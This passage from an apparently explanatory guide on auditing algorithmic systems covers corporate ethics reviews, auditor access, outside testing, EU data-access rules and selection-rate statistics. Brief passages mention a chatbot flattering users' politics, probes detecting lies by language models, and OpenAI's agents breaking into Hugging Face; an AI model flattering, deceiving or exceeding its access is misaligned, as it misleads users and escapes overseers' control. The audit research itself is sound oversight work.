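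A reviewer who reports to the technical chief is close to the engineers and more likely to see designs early, but the same chief answers for late launches. The head lawyer has more distance from the product and may treat every question as one about liability. Rakova and colleagues cite Bamberger and Mulligan's research on corporate privacy work, which recommends getting privacy onto the board's agenda and placing experts within the business units. An ethics review could follow the same pattern, with specialists in the product teams and a head who reports to a committee of directors. That reporting line is also more likely to survive reorganisations, which can be frequent, as one intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months.

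Companies have reasons to keep findings confidential. Engineers may speak more freely if the findings stay private, and a detailed report can expose trade secrets or help people cheat the system. Twitter still published one of its tests in full. After users complained in 2020 that its automatic cropping of photo previews seemed to favour white faces, the company's machine-learning ethics team ran pairs of faces through the software and reported the results in May 2021. The difference from equal treatment was 8% in favour of women over men and 4% in favour of white people over Black people. By then Twitter had begun showing full photos on phones instead of cropping them. The head of the team, Rumman Chowdhury, concluded that people should decide how to crop a picture themselves.

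This review began only after launch, in response to a public complaint, but it used the company's own model and contributed to a change that every user could see. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the team lost almost all its members in mass layoffs. Outsiders can still read the review's method and results, which they probably couldn't do if the company hadn't published the report.

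Microsoft regularly publishes figures on its reviews. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses" and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. A use is sensitive if it could significantly affect someone's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Teams must notify a central office about any such use, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a filing with the OECD. The company also publishes accounts of selected cases, such as the memory feature of its Copilot assistant.

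About 450 sensitive-use reviews a year is a lot of activity, but their effect depends on how many projects the reviewers stopped, delayed or changed. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it has declined to build or deploy some applications. One easily verified change came in June 2022, when Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features of its face-analysis service that inferred people's emotions, gender and age, partly because experts don't agree on what an emotion is or how to read it from a face. Existing customers had a year to stop using the features.

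### Putting the review under a lawyer

Some companies have a lawyer commission the review to help keep its findings out of court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other in confidence to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A test showing that a hiring tool rejects older applicants more often could become the plaintiffs' best evidence, so a cautious company may prefer not to run it unless a lawyer, or a law that rewards candid self-testing, can keep the results out of court.

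Privilege covers less than companies sometimes hope. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so plaintiffs can still demand the applicants' records and scores and repeat the test. Commissioning a report through lawyers may not make it privileged. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, its lawyers commissioned a report from a security firm. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over, because the bank would have needed a very similar document for business reasons anyway. The Court of Justice held in Akzo Nobel (2010) that a company's correspondence with its in-house lawyers is not privileged in EU competition investigations.

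Secrecy also hinders the work, because engineers need the findings to fix the product, but sharing them too widely can forfeit legal privilege. A company that wants to cite a favourable report in its defence may also have to disclose the unfavourable parts. It is better to keep the lawyers' advice on liability privileged and put the test results, the decision and the list of repairs in the ordinary design history file. This does make the plaintiffs' job easier, as a defence lawyer would object, but a company that keeps test results from its own engineers loses most of the benefit of testing.

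### Staff who object

Reviewers are useful only if they sometimes say no, but several people interviewed by Ali and colleagues thought saying no could damage their careers. One had started his company's AI ethics work and left because he expected to be the one reporting problems just before a launch, with nothing to protect him. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the five-stage procedure and left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru says the company fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the procedure, for what it called breaches of its conduct and security policies.

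In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The researchers accuse the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI says they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

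Outsiders can rarely settle disputes of this kind, because the evidence is in personnel files. A company can make them less likely by agreeing on the rules in advance. Reviewers should know what they may share with outside evaluators and have the right to record a dissent in the file. They should also be able to reach the directors without going through the product manager, who should have no say in the reviewers' appraisals.

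The law gives reviewers partial protection. US employment law forbids retaliation against employees who oppose what they reasonably believe to be unlawful discrimination, and the EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Neither law offers much protection to a reviewer who thinks a product is lawful but harmful. One person Metcalf and colleagues interviewed defined ethics as exactly what lies outside regulation.

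### The conflict of interest

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company whose product they examine, and warn that the audit can turn into reputation management. Hired audit firms also have a conflict of interest, but they at least have other clients. Several interview studies describe how the conflict worked from day to day in an earlier period of the industry.

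Rakova and colleagues spoke to 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Most said their companies acted only under outside pressure, above all from bad press, and some staff won arguments by asking what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica found out. Eleven of the 26 did their ethics work in their own time. Metcalf and colleagues heard that ethics makes no money but can save a lot. That argument helps when a harm would be expensive for the company, but much less when a scoring tool wrongly rejects an applicant who never learns why.

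By 2022, when Ali and colleagues did their fieldwork, people doing ethics work found their coworkers mostly friendly, and the obstacles had become more subtle. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the harm prevented by slowing the platform down would outweigh the downsides. He never saw anyone find such proof, and without it the company pursued engagement by default. A director at another large firm said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias.

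*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. Since 2023, practitioners have more often reported specialised jobs, established fairness tests and oversight committees, and good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets. But more than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams are short of people and time, and many staff fear that their reviews are becoming a box-ticking exercise.

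Most of the review's 161 studies rely on what practitioners told interviewers, and people in any department will say their budget is too small. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, so this literature is much better evidence of how reviewers experience their work than of how often they prevent harm. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

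Money and authority may not be enough, either. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports on an attempt to improve the templates, checklists and audits at one technology organisation. It found that the larger problem was staff who felt no connection to the process and resisted it. The study covered only that organisation, but the director who saw no need for a fairness team had a similar attitude.

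### Telling a working review from a nominal one

A customer, regulator or journalist can ask a company for evidence on the following points. The letting company could ask the developer of its tenant-screening tool for this evidence before signing a contract.

- When did the review start? The file should show a date before the team trained the model or promised a launch. A review that began two weeks before release could probably change little more than the wording of a notice.
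- Which products did the company drop, delay or redesign as a result? A good answer names at least one and describes what changed. If several hundred reviews ended in several hundred approvals, either somebody screens out the bad ideas earlier, which the company should be able to show, or the reviewers don't refuse anything.
- Who overruled the reviewers last time, and why? There should be a name and a written reason. A company where this has never happened may have very agreeable managers or very timid reviewers.
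- What did the reviewers fail to get? They will have asked for data, money or time that they didn't receive, and an honest report mentions it.
- Did the repairs happen? Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said that they had made recommendations nobody carried out. The file should contain a second test, done after the repair.
- What became of the people who objected? It is a good sign if they still work there and still review products.

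The company may refuse to answer, or may send only a brochure about its principles. An outsider with no right to documents can still compare old and new versions of a product's public documentation, check whether features disappeared after a reported review, and look up how long the last few heads of the ethics team stayed. Former advisory board members are also worth calling if they haven't signed nondisclosure agreements.

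## Deciding what an auditor may see, and testing from outside

An auditor can learn little about how a product treats people from its public documentation alone, so they need to see the system at work. The access they get limits what they can conclude. They should agree on this access before signing a contract and describe it in their report, because a finding of "no bias" is much weaker evidence if they saw 50 sample decisions than if they saw the full log.

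### Seven kinds of access

The hypothetical letting company from the earlier sections plans to refuse applicants who score below 50 out of 100. The table shows what an auditor of its screening tool could learn from each kind of access.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public behaviour | What the company tells applicants, and what refused applicants report | How many people the company refuses, and whether the tool or an agent refused them |
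| Queries | Whether changing one detail of an invented application changes the decision | How many real applicants have that detail |
| Scores | Effects too small to change that decision | Why the score moved |
| Decision logs | How many real applicants the company refused, and how often agents overruled the tool | Whether the refused applicants would have paid |
| Training data | Which people are missing or wrongly labelled | What the model learned from the data |
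| Internal workings | Which inputs the model uses and how it combines them | Who applies, and what agents do with the score |
| Documents and staff | Who chose the cut-off of 50, why, and what earlier tests found | Whether the system behaves as the documents claim |

An auditor doesn't necessarily get these in order. Some read every document without permission to run a single query.

An auditor who can see scores as well as decisions can detect effects that don't show in the decisions alone. For example, changing an applicant's surname may not change the decision, because the applicant passes either way. If the auditor can also see that the score fell from 74 to 61, they know that the surname affects the score and that an applicant nearer the cut-off could lose a flat because of it.

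Decision logs record what happened to real people, so they are usually the most valuable evidence for detecting discrimination. But they cover only people who applied, and the auditor can compare groups only if each applicant's group is recorded or can be estimated.

### The case against relying on queries

Outside auditors often have only black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors also need white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning information such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

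They argue that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, and so misses rare failures. Even a simple credit form with 20 questions and five possible answers to each allows about 95 trillion combinations. If the form is scored by adding up points, an auditor who sees the points table can read its whole logic on one page.

An auditor who can only query a system also has trouble telling which part of it caused a result. If the letting company's software discards applications without a previous address before the model scores the rest, the auditor would see the refusals but might blame the model. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. Auditors who infer explanations from outputs alone often get the cause wrong. This matters to someone like the Austrian phone customer, who needed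 the real reason in order to challenge it.

An auditor can find faults by querying a system, but no finite number of queries can prove that it has none. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to flatter a user's politics. An auditor could read thousands of conversations without finding a case. The evidence that the chatbot doesn't do this would be much stronger if the auditor could also show that the model's internal calculations contain no trace of the user's politics.

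Much of this research concerns image recognition and large language models, and auditing a small scoring model may need less specialised work. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. This access gives the auditor direct evidence about the system, works for any type of model and lets the auditor test situations that haven't happened yet. The auditor can also submit the same case repeatedly, which is hard to do with a human loan officer. The two positions are compatible, since a regulator could guarantee black-box access in every audit and require more access when the question calls for it.

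### Trade secrets and personal data

Companies object that deeper access could expose their trade secrets. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it is somewhat persuasive for code on its own. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) point out in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* that developers are unlikely to have written misconduct into the code explicitly. Google's argument gives little reason to withhold the training data or the model itself.

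Casper and colleagues propose several ways to protect a developer's secrets. The developer can build a remote interface through which auditors run their own analyses without copying the model, though an interface that is both flexible and secure is hard to design. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do at the plants they inspect, or sign confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. The developer's engineers already know its secrets and sometimes leave for competitors, so a well-supervised auditor may not add much risk. Casper and colleagues also suggest a procedure for settling a developer's objections to particular requests.

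The privacy objection is stronger, because the letting company's log would contain thousands of people's bank transactions. But the usual ways of protecting such data can make an audit less accurate. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor only had to compare results between groups, one of the simplest tasks in the field, but removing details from individual records or anonymising them could still raise the error enough to make the assessment unreliable.

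Totals protected by differential privacy work better. The company adds random noise to its figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Harpenau and colleagues report that audits of such totals are reliable unless the noise is very strong or the sample is small. In one example, the audit needed a sample about four times larger because of the noise. Synthetic records, which imitate real people's data, gave unreliable results in at least some cases. The letting company could avoid much of the problem by allowing the auditor to analyse the real log on the company's premises and take away only totals.

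Even on-site access can be narrow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation that followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

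### What more access is worth

Goyal and colleagues also tested how much an audit improves when the auditor gets more access, data or computing power. They used a small neural network, which they call a probe, as the auditor, and varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was.

In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each on 5,000 invented records with five inputs, including group membership. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and measured its error on another 253 held out for testing.

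The first of the five access levels gave the classifier's yes-or-no decision. The second added the raw score, and each of the last three opened one of the classifier's hidden layers, where it does its intermediate calculations. Half of the queries came from each group.

| What the researchers increased | Range | Fall in the average error |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per estimate | 4 to 100 | 4 to 10 percentage points, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters |
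| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 2 to 10 percentage points |
| Access to the classifier | Decisions only, up to all hidden layers | 1 to 3 percentage points |

With 100 queries and a large probe, decisions alone gave a fairly accurate estimate of the gap, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The number of queries affects how precise the estimate is. If about half of each group passes and an auditor tests 50 people per group, the difference in pass rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,250 people per group.

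Access mattered more in the other two tasks. In one, the probe had to tell whether a reported response belonged to the query. Goyal and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With only the decisions, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. Seeing the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

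The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90. It scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. But probes with full access and the most data fell from an average of 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from their training data, and for some kinds extra access made them worse.

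The fairness result may not carry over directly to a real hiring or lending tool. The classifiers were tiny, their data came from random distributions, and the auditor always knew which group a person belonged to. No real auditor has 1,155 similar systems with known gaps to learn from. Some of the apparent benefit of extra computation comes from the experiment's design, because the smallest probes had only one or two units per layer when they had to process 100 queries. The main charts show the best of 64 runs, so a typical run would do worse.

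Still, the result suggests that an auditor who wants to know how large a disparity is should ask the letting company for records of more decisions before asking for the model's internals. The auditor will probably need more internal access to find the cause of the disparity or confirm that the records are genuine.

### Testing without permission

If a company refuses to help, an auditor can create their own evidence, for example with a matched-profile test like Bertrand and Mullainathan's. The auditor sends pairs of applications that differ only in one detail, such as the name. Before sending any, they fix the number of pairs and the outcome to count. They also randomise which version goes first and which wording goes with which name, so that neither order nor wording can explain a difference in the results.

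Testing with matched pairs of invented people works well for job advertisements and price quotes. It is harder with lenders and landlords, who check identity and bank records, because faking those could be fraud. Auditors can instead recruit real people with similar finances, but the pairs never match exactly. Either way, the test measures the whole process, so the auditor may not know whether software or a person rejected the application.

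To test feeds and search results, auditors often use automated accounts, known as sock puppets, that follow a script and record what the platform shows them. Because auditors control how the accounts differ, they can draw conclusions about causes, though a script only roughly imitates a person.

Scraping means using a program to copy what a website displays. It can collect a great deal of material, but only what is still on the site. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) distinguish samples of posts taken before moderation from samples taken after it. Scraping produces the second kind, so an auditor who finds few illegal posts can't tell whether the platform removed others or users rarely wrote any. The auditor also can't count the lawful posts the platform removed by mistake.

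Some platforms offer an official data interface, which saves auditors work but makes them dependent on what the company chooses to supply. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Auditors can also buy advertisements and study the platform's reports on who saw them. Researchers did this with housing advertisements on Facebook, and the US government later sued Meta over the same issue.

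Users can also donate data, usually by installing a browser extension that records what they see. The data reflect real people's experience, including the effects of years of past behaviour. But volunteers are rarely typical users, and they differ in too many ways for an auditor to say which characteristic caused a result.

### An audit of TikTok's recommendations

*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 US presidential race* (2025), by Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues, reports 323 experiments with automated accounts placed in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each account, except those in a neutral comparison group, first watched videos favouring one party. All the accounts then watched what TikTok recommended. Between 30 April and 11 November 2024 they saw about 394,000 videos, which the researchers classified by political content.

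Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side. The imbalance appeared in all three states and remained after the researchers accounted for likes, views and other measures of popularity.

The study is good evidence that the accounts received different treatment, but it doesn't show that anyone at TikTok intended this. The recommender may have learned the pattern from what real users watch. People also search, comment and skip videos in ways the accounts did not.

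This design can fail because an account may not acquire the characteristic the auditor wants to test. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts posing as users aged 22 to 25 and found that watching partisan videos was not enough to make TikTok's recommendations political. The researchers therefore had the accounts run searches as well, and checked the result by collecting about 60 recommended videos per account without playing them. Earlier work suggested that TikTok devotes 30–50% of its feed to a user's known interests. On that basis, only 18 to 30 of the 60 videos would reflect the account's training, a small sample for any one account.

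Traces of earlier sessions can also contaminate the results. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube, used each automated account only once, in a separate browser set to Kyrgyz, on computers in Kyrgyzstan. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) copied TikTok accounts after a shared training period and then gave the copies different feed controls. This makes it more likely that a later difference comes from the control rather than the account's history.

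The auditor also needs a comparison group. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit of Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow. Accounts that used the suggestions ended up with less uniform networks than accounts that ignored them. An auditor who looked only at the accounts that used them could have concluded that the suggestions made networks more uniform, when they had the opposite effect.

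*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reported that audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. An auditor should therefore publish the dates, scripts and account settings, and repeat the test before claiming that a problem persists.

### Whether the named companies improved

A well-known outside audit also gives some evidence on whether publicity changes products. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ labelled faces as male or female, using 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%, but error rates were far higher for darker-skinned women.

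Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit hadn't named.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, original audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

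Within seven months of the audit, all three named companies released new versions that made fewer errors, and they then did better than the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. Publicity probably contributed, but the comparison isn't conclusive, because nobody had measured the newcomers earlier and the named companies might have been working on improvements anyway. The named companies also knew what kind of photos the auditors had used, so the gains may have been smaller on other pictures.

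The conditions were also unusually favourable, because anyone could buy access to these products and repeat the test, and customers could switch to a competitor. In tenant screening, a rejected tenant can't choose another tool, and the developer might not sell queries to critics.

### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to data from very large platforms and search engines. The right is for research on systemic risks in the EU and on the measures platforms take against them, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

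Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the platform, and both academics and researchers at non-profit organisations may qualify. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which could include user profiles, moderation flags and the results of the platform's own experiments. The detailed rules for accessing this data took effect on 29 October 2025.

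To get non-public data, a researcher needs a link to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, a data protection impact assessment and a secure place to keep the data. A study of several platforms requires a separate application for each. The regulator in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland, decides whether to approve the application. If it does, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes on the grounds that it lacks the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. If it asks for changes, it must suggest an alternative.

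The procedure has been slow. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports on a mid-September 2026 talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. More than ten months after the rules took effect, regulators had approved no applications for non-public data. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller found these superficial, so applicants have to guess what to request. For public data, application procedures vary greatly between platforms, and some platforms are slow to answer.

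Part of the dispute is over the word "data", which neither the DSA nor the 2025 rules define, as Annabell (2026) observes in *Regulating a floating signifier*. Platforms tend to read it as ready-made, anonymised totals. That reading would exclude much of what qualitative researchers need and, on Zaccour and colleagues' evidence, could also weaken statistical audits.

Article 40 also leaves out most of the systems that decide about jobs, loans and homes. A researcher could try to use it to study discrimination in LinkedIn's job recommendations, because LinkedIn is a designated platform. But Article 40 gives no access to the letting company's tool or to an employer's recruitment software. Peers (2026) adds in *Digital Services Act* that the courts haven't yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA themselves.

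### Contracts and lawsuits

Most large platforms prohibit scraping and fake accounts in their terms of service. A researcher who ignores the terms may lose their accounts or face a claim for breach of contract, even if the research breaks no criminal law.

US courts have reduced the risk that outside auditors will be prosecuted. Christian Sandvig, lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, and other researchers challenged the federal computer-crime law, and in 2020 a federal court in Washington held that merely violating a website's terms to study discrimination would not be a crime under it. Companies can still sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn failed at a preliminary stage to show that the data company hiQ had probably broken the same law by scraping public profiles, but in 2022 a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

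X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over its research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. Defending such a case is expensive even for the winner, so a small organisation may give in earlier. Zaccour and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group that was investigating Instagram's algorithm with data volunteers donated from their feeds, and stopped under pressure from the company.

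European law gives researchers a better argument when they collect public data under Article 40(12), and the Commission fined X in 2025 partly because its terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping. The protection doesn't obviously extend to fake accounts or to researchers who fail the Article's conditions. Before starting, an auditor should get legal advice in each country involved, collect no more personal data than the question requires, and have an ethics board review any test that takes up real people's time. A written record of these steps will help if the company complains.

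### Checking that the audited system is the one in use

The system a company shows an auditor may differ from the one that makes its decisions. The best safeguard is a fixed record of every version, with its release date, settings and digital fingerprint. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the system's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. The auditor calculates it at the start and end of the audit and compares it with the one recorded for the live system. For the letting company, the record must cover the cut-off as well as the model.

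The auditor should also draw a random sample from the live decision log, rather than let the company choose the cases, and run it through the audited version. If all 500 results in a sample match the logged decisions, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of all logged decisions would differ. Rerunning the cases requires the log to store each applicant's data as the tool received it, because a bank balance or court record may have changed since then.

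A perfect match proves little if the log is incomplete, so the auditor can compare the number of entries with a separate count, such as refusal letters or the developer's invoices for each score, and ask some applicants for their own copies of the decision. On a platform, Sekwenz and colleagues' distinction applies again, and the sample should include posts from before moderation as well as those that remain online. EU rules for audits of very large platforms require auditors to justify their sample sizes and sampling methods.

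The audit report should state the system version and dates it covers, and the contract should require the company to announce later changes. After a significant change, the auditor should repeat the sampling before anyone relies on the old finding.

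## Measuring whether outcomes differ between groups

Once an auditor has a reliable log of decisions, they can count how often people in each group get a favorable outcome. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool picks 50 of the men and 40 of the women for interview. The selection rate is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so the ratio is 0.8 for women and 1 for men.

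### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, sets the threshold at an impact ratio of 0.8. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, so the tool passes. If the tool had picked 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78 and it would fail.

The four-fifths rule was never meant to make a finding of adverse impact depend on one applicant. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, notes that the rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Under the guidelines, a gap that passes the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and one that fails may not count if it is based on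 small numbers.

The guidelines may not last much longer. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute. Its opinion doesn't bind the courts. The EEOC plans to rescind its own interpretive rules in the guidelines, and its agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The calculation would still be useful without the guidelines, and New York City's law on hiring tools requires it separately.

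### Choices that change the ratio

A very small group can distort every other group's ratio. If the tool picks three of the four applicants from a small ethnic group, that group's selection rate is 0.75, and the ratio for a group with a rate of 0.5 drops to 0.67. The auditor can use the largest group as the comparison instead, but should say so and show both results.

When a tool gives scores, the result also depends on the cut-off. New York City's law requires auditors to count the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own thresholds. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 540 men and 460 women score above the median. The ratio of women to men is 0.85. If the employer interviews only about the top tenth, it might invite 118 men and 83 women, and the ratio falls to 0.70. A small difference in average scores often produces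 a much larger gap at the top, so auditors should use the employer's cut-off.

Combining different jobs can create a gap or hide one. The table splits the 200 applicants from the first example between two jobs.

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Sales job | 45 of 75 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Design job | 5 of 25 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

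The tool selects men and women at the same rate for each job. The overall ratio is 0.8 only because a larger share of the women applied for the job that is harder to get. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each job before combining them. The auditor may still want to ask why fewer women applied for the sales job, especially if an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement.

### Chance and small groups

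Even a tool that treats men and women alike will rarely select exactly the same share of each. The usual test divides the gap between the two rates by the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants. In the example, p is 90/200, or 0.45. The gap is 0.1 and the denominator is about 0.07, so z is about 1.4. If the tool treated the sexes alike, about 16% of audits this size would show a gap at least this large. By convention, auditors call a result statistically significant when that percentage is below 5%, which means z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

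If the audit covers 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the selection rates are unchanged, the ratio is still 0.8 but z is about 4.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in fewer than one audit in 100,000.

With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. The smaller employer's data are therefore compatible with a severe disadvantage for women and with a slight advantage, so a z of 1.4 doesn't show that its tool is fair. With 1,000 per group, the interval runs from 0.73 to 0.88. Giving the interval makes a report much harder to misread than writing "no significant difference".

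Before collecting data, the auditor can work out how many people they need for an 80% chance of a significant result if the gap between groups is real.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 0.60 | About 90 |
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | About 390 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | About 1,600 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | About 6,700 |

An audit of 100 men and 100 women would miss a real gap between success rates of 50% and 40% about 70% of the time. Selective employers are particularly hard to audit because few people in either group succeed.

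Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold causes false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. For example, if a tool selects every applicant with a probability of 50%, it will select three or fewer from a group of ten about 17% of the time. That group's selection rate is then at most 0.6 times the expected rate, which fails the four-fifths rule by chance alone. If a tool instead selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women for interview, the ratio of 0.9 passes the rule, even though 500 fewer women than men get an interview and the difference is highly statistically significant (z is about 7).

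*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), part of the same research, proposes a Wald test for large groups, which works much like the z calculation above, and a Bayesian method for small ones. The Bayesian method starts from a range of plausible selection rates and updates it with the data. If a tool selects three of ten people, and the auditor starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, the updated range is about 11% to 61%, which is too wide to support any conclusion about fairness. Ferrara uses the term "no-power zone" for cases where a group is too small for the test to detect a given disparity.

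An auditor should report a group that is too small to test reliably as untested. Leaving it out would make the results look better than they are, and the smallest groups often include the people with most reason to worry. The auditor can combine several years of data, provided the tool hasn't changed much, or send matched test applications. If the group has only ten applicants, say, the auditor can also read their files, which takes an afternoon and may reveal more than a statistic would.

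Splitting applicants into many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. In 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is about 64%. The auditor should choose the main comparisons in advance and report how many they made. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the most flattering result.

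### Applicants with no recorded group

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose the first example had another 30 applicants with no recorded sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest possible selection rate for a group by assigning all the missing people to it:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Here x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown, and the other figures count only applicants whose group is known. If all 30 unknown applicants were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/130, or about 0.31. If it selected them all, the rate would be 70/130, or about 0.54. Dividing these rates by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.62 and 1.08.

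The calculation holds the men's rate fixed, although some of the 30 are probably men. Letting both rates vary widens the range slightly, to between 0.61 and 1.10. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If half of them are women, the same formula with an x of 15 gives a range of 0.70 to 0.96. An even split is more plausible, but people who expect discrimination may be less willing to answer, and nobody can check this from the log.

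Gerchick and colleagues also want auditors to publish the selection rate among people who gave no information, which sometimes narrows the range. The rate would barely help here. If the tool selected 12 of the 30, all 12 could be women or all could be men, so the ratio could still be anywhere between about 0.61 and 1.10.

Missing data affect small groups most. With the same 30 people missing, the ratio for a group with two known applicants, one of them selected, could be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.94. Across New York City's published audits, enough data was often missing that an apparent pass could have been a failure.

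### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates ignore whether a decision was correct. If the auditor knows what happened afterwards, they can also compare the tool's mistakes. For a lender's tool that predicts who will default:

- The false positive rate is the share of people who would have repaid that the tool marks as future defaulters.
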